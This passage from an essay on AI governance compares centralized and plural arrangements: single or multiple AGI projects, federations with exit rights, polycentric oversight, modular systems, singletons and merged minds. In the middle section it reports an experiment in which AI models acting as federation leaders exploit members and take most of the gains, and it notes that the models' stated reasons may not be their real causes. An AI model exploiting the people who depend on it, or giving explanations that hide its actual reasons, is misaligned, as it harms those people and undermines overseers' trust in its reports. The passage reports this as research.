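*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an earlier Forethought note, is less favourable to centralization. It compares a single project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones. Merging the projects would reduce racing within the West, but might lead China to speed up. Thieves would have fewer security systems to break into, but a stronger motive to try. The note's tentative conclusion is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power too much. A single project could promise to sell access to its best models and accept outside checks, but it could break those promises more easily than a company that needs to keep its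 customers.

The two notes contradict each other less than they seem to, because the later one proposes that governments share control. Its author was still unsure whether this would be better than well-regulated private companies. The earlier note also argues that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Centralizing only the worst dangers

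A central authority could control a few catastrophic technologies and leave everything else alone. The world already does something like this with smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington, but the system has still greatly reduced the number of places where an accident could release smallpox, and it leaves countries free to run their own hospitals.

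Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a similar proposal for AI, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, particularly AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. The author wasn't sure that developers could separate the two. A model that is good at planning medical experiments may also be good at planning AI experiments.

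In such a system, whoever defines "dangerous" can end the diversity. An authority that may search any laboratory for smallpox could add encryption to its list of dangers next year, then political organizing. As a safeguard, a separate body could write the list, and each item could expire unless several governments renewed it. The countries could still share a fatal flaw, because they would all depend on the same inspectors to recognize a new threat.

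The 2024 Forethought note suggests another division of work, in which several companies could develop AI but a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, this second approval would add safety only if the central body judged independently, without relying on the companies' own AI to check their applications.

### Federations and the right to leave

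A federation can keep its centre honest by letting members leave. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, showed why this threat becomes weaker as the federation grows. In their model, m members, including the leader, share a fixed cost of 1 in each round. If one leaves, each remaining member's share rises by

1/(m − 1) − 1/m = 1/[m(m − 1)]

The leader of a group of three therefore loses about 0.17 a round when a member leaves, but the leader of a group of 30 loses only about 0.001, and so has little reason to treat any one member well.

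In the main example, a leader can gain 0.4 a round by exploiting a member, and members can leave every five rounds. If exploited members always leave and nobody replaces them, the threat of leaving can restrain the leader of a group of up to seven. By the same formula, the limit would be 16 if members could leave after every round, but only three if they had to wait 20 rounds. A right to leave after a long notice period may therefore do little to restrain a leader.

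Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 copies of the AI model GPT-6 Luna play the game. In all ten runs, several moderate-sized groups coexisted, but they kept growing, exploiting members, breaking up and forming again. Leaders took about 92% of the gains from cooperation when everyone started alone and 104% when everyone started in one group. In the second case, the other members together did worse than they would have alone.

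Exploited members always had to leave, but leaders could often replace them. In the same situations, a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, began new exploitation 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly stressed that new or returning members would replace those who left, while Luna's stressed the harm of losing members. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices.

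A province is harder to replace than a player in this game, so its threat to leave may carry more weight. But leaving a real federation can also do far more damage. Britain left the European Union in 2020 after years of negotiation, and the EU had no army that could have stopped it. When eleven southern states tried to leave the United States in 1860–61, the attempt led to a civil war. In a federation with one army, the people who command it can use it to end the diversity among members.

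The provinces may also behave alike after they separate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warned that many centres can share power and still all respond to the same situation in the same way. They did not test whether leaders running on the same model make the same mistakes. If every province used one model to plan its food supply, the right to leave would not protect them from a flaw in that model.

### Overlapping authorities

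The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), she found governments, private groups and citizens governing these resources together, in what she called a "polycentric" system. For example, farmers in a valley might divide the water among themselves, while a regional court settles their disputes and a national agency monitors the whole river. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies her principle of "nested enterprises" to AI, with each layer providing what the layer inside it lacks.

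*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives two advantages of such systems. Different places can try different rules, which helps people find good ones sooner. Anyone who wants to take control also has to win over many separate bodies that can block a decision. No single official can easily end this diversity, although a national government may be able to abolish the local bodies one by one.

The same ability to block decisions can delay the response to an emergency. Ostrom's graduated penalties also suit some dangers better than others. A village can fine a farmer a little for taking too much water and more if he does it again, but a laboratory's first serious offence may start a pandemic. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* identifies graduated penalties as the least developed part of shared AI governance.

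Group size depends partly on how well people can monitor each other. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which Chilean fishers often formed one large group when monitoring was easy. Without central control or monitoring, they formed many much smaller groups. Better monitoring might therefore reduce the number of centres even if nobody intends to create a central power. Overlapping authorities can also share a flaw. For example, the farmers, the court and the agency may all trust the same faulty rainfall forecast.

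### Systems that can come apart

A modular system consists of parts that work together but can also run separately. On 4 November 2006, the operator of a German power line switched it off so a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded, and the European grid split into three. More than 15 million households lost power, but most of the grid kept working, and operators reconnected the three parts in under 40 minutes.

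Isolation also has drawbacks. Texas runs a mostly separate grid, which usually protects it from blackouts elsewhere. In February 2021, when extreme cold shut down many of its power stations, it couldn't import enough electricity from its neighbours, and more than 200 people died in the storm and blackouts. A module therefore needs links strong enough to supply it in an emergency, and a way to cut them when a failure could spread through them.

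*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives seL4 as an example of modular software. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that lets each program use only the memory and other resources it has been explicitly granted, so an attacker who breaks into one program can't automatically reach the others. Engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation works, and seL4 helped autonomous systems withstand attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

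In both examples, whoever controls the connections can prevent the modules from being separated. If one program operated every circuit breaker on a continent, a single error could keep them closed while a fault spread. The modules might also share a defect. Cutting the link between two hospitals stops a computer virus from spreading between them, but if both use the same faulty program to calculate doses, patients in both will still get the wrong amount.

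### A singleton that keeps its own variety

If a good singleton kept different societies within itself, as Bostrom suggested, a bad idea in one would not ruin the others. A superintelligent singleton might also increase its diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate variations and select among them.

But Bostrom said only that a superintelligent singleton might do this if more diversity would help it achieve its goals. A province that seemed useless or embarrassing might not meet that condition, even if it was the only one prepared for a danger that nobody had foreseen. The singleton could also end the diversity whenever it chose. If the provinces had enough power to stop it, the world would no longer have a singleton.

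This would be less dangerous if the inhabitants elected the central authority, because removing a province's freedom would then require the consent of many other provinces. The provinces could also keep their own archives, seed stores and courts, which would help if the centre collapsed or made an honest mistake, but much less if it became hostile. Even very different provinces would depend on the centre for protection, so an error in its defence system could destroy them all.

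### Safeguards for merged minds

People who link their minds could reserve the right to separate, but they may stop wanting to. A stronger safeguard would be a link that ends automatically every month and restarts only if each member chooses to rejoin after a week apart. During that week, members could compare shared beliefs with what they saw for themselves. Someone outside the link should control the timer, because the linked group might vote to remove the break. Even then, members would keep any false memories after they separated.

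Slime mould cells can live separately, come together to reproduce and then disperse again. Millidge suggested that minds might do something similar, joining for a task and leaving afterwards. He also thought a merged mind would need values that many minds could accept, because nobody would join one devoted to something they didn't care about. This might make its values more moderate at first, but it wouldn't protect members who could no longer leave.

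A community could also keep some members permanently unlinked. These members could test the water and grow food without using the group's shared knowledge. But if they read the same news and ate from the same stores as the group, they would still share many of its dangers. Their number might also shrink, because linking would bring benefits. If 5% of the unlinked joined each year and nobody replaced them, only about one in thirteen would remain after 50 years. The community might therefore have to pay people to stay unlinked.

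Separate stores of memory would help the group recover from a falsehood it had already accepted. They should include old copies that the linked minds can read but not change. If a false memory entered the group in March and nobody noticed until September, a copy from February could reveal the difference, but one from August would already contain the false memory. People outside the group would need to hold some of these copies and know how to use them, because the linked members might believe the false memory and reject the correct copy.

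A merged mind would also need protection against some of its own parts. Millidge compared a part that starts reproducing for its own benefit to a cancer. But a mind that destroyed every part that disagreed with it would lose those that might notice its mistakes. One way to distinguish dissenting parts from cancerous ones would be to limit each part's computing power and number of copies, and let it think freely within those limits. A dissenting part could then test an unpopular idea without taking over the mind, as long as the majority could not lower the limits.

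Distance might eventually force even a closely merged mind to let its distant parts decide many things alone, because a signal takes nearly 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and years to reach another star. Millidge thought a mind might refuse to send out parts that would drift too far from its values. If it sent them anyway, they would become separate decision-makers, but at first they would have the same flaws as the mind that sent them.
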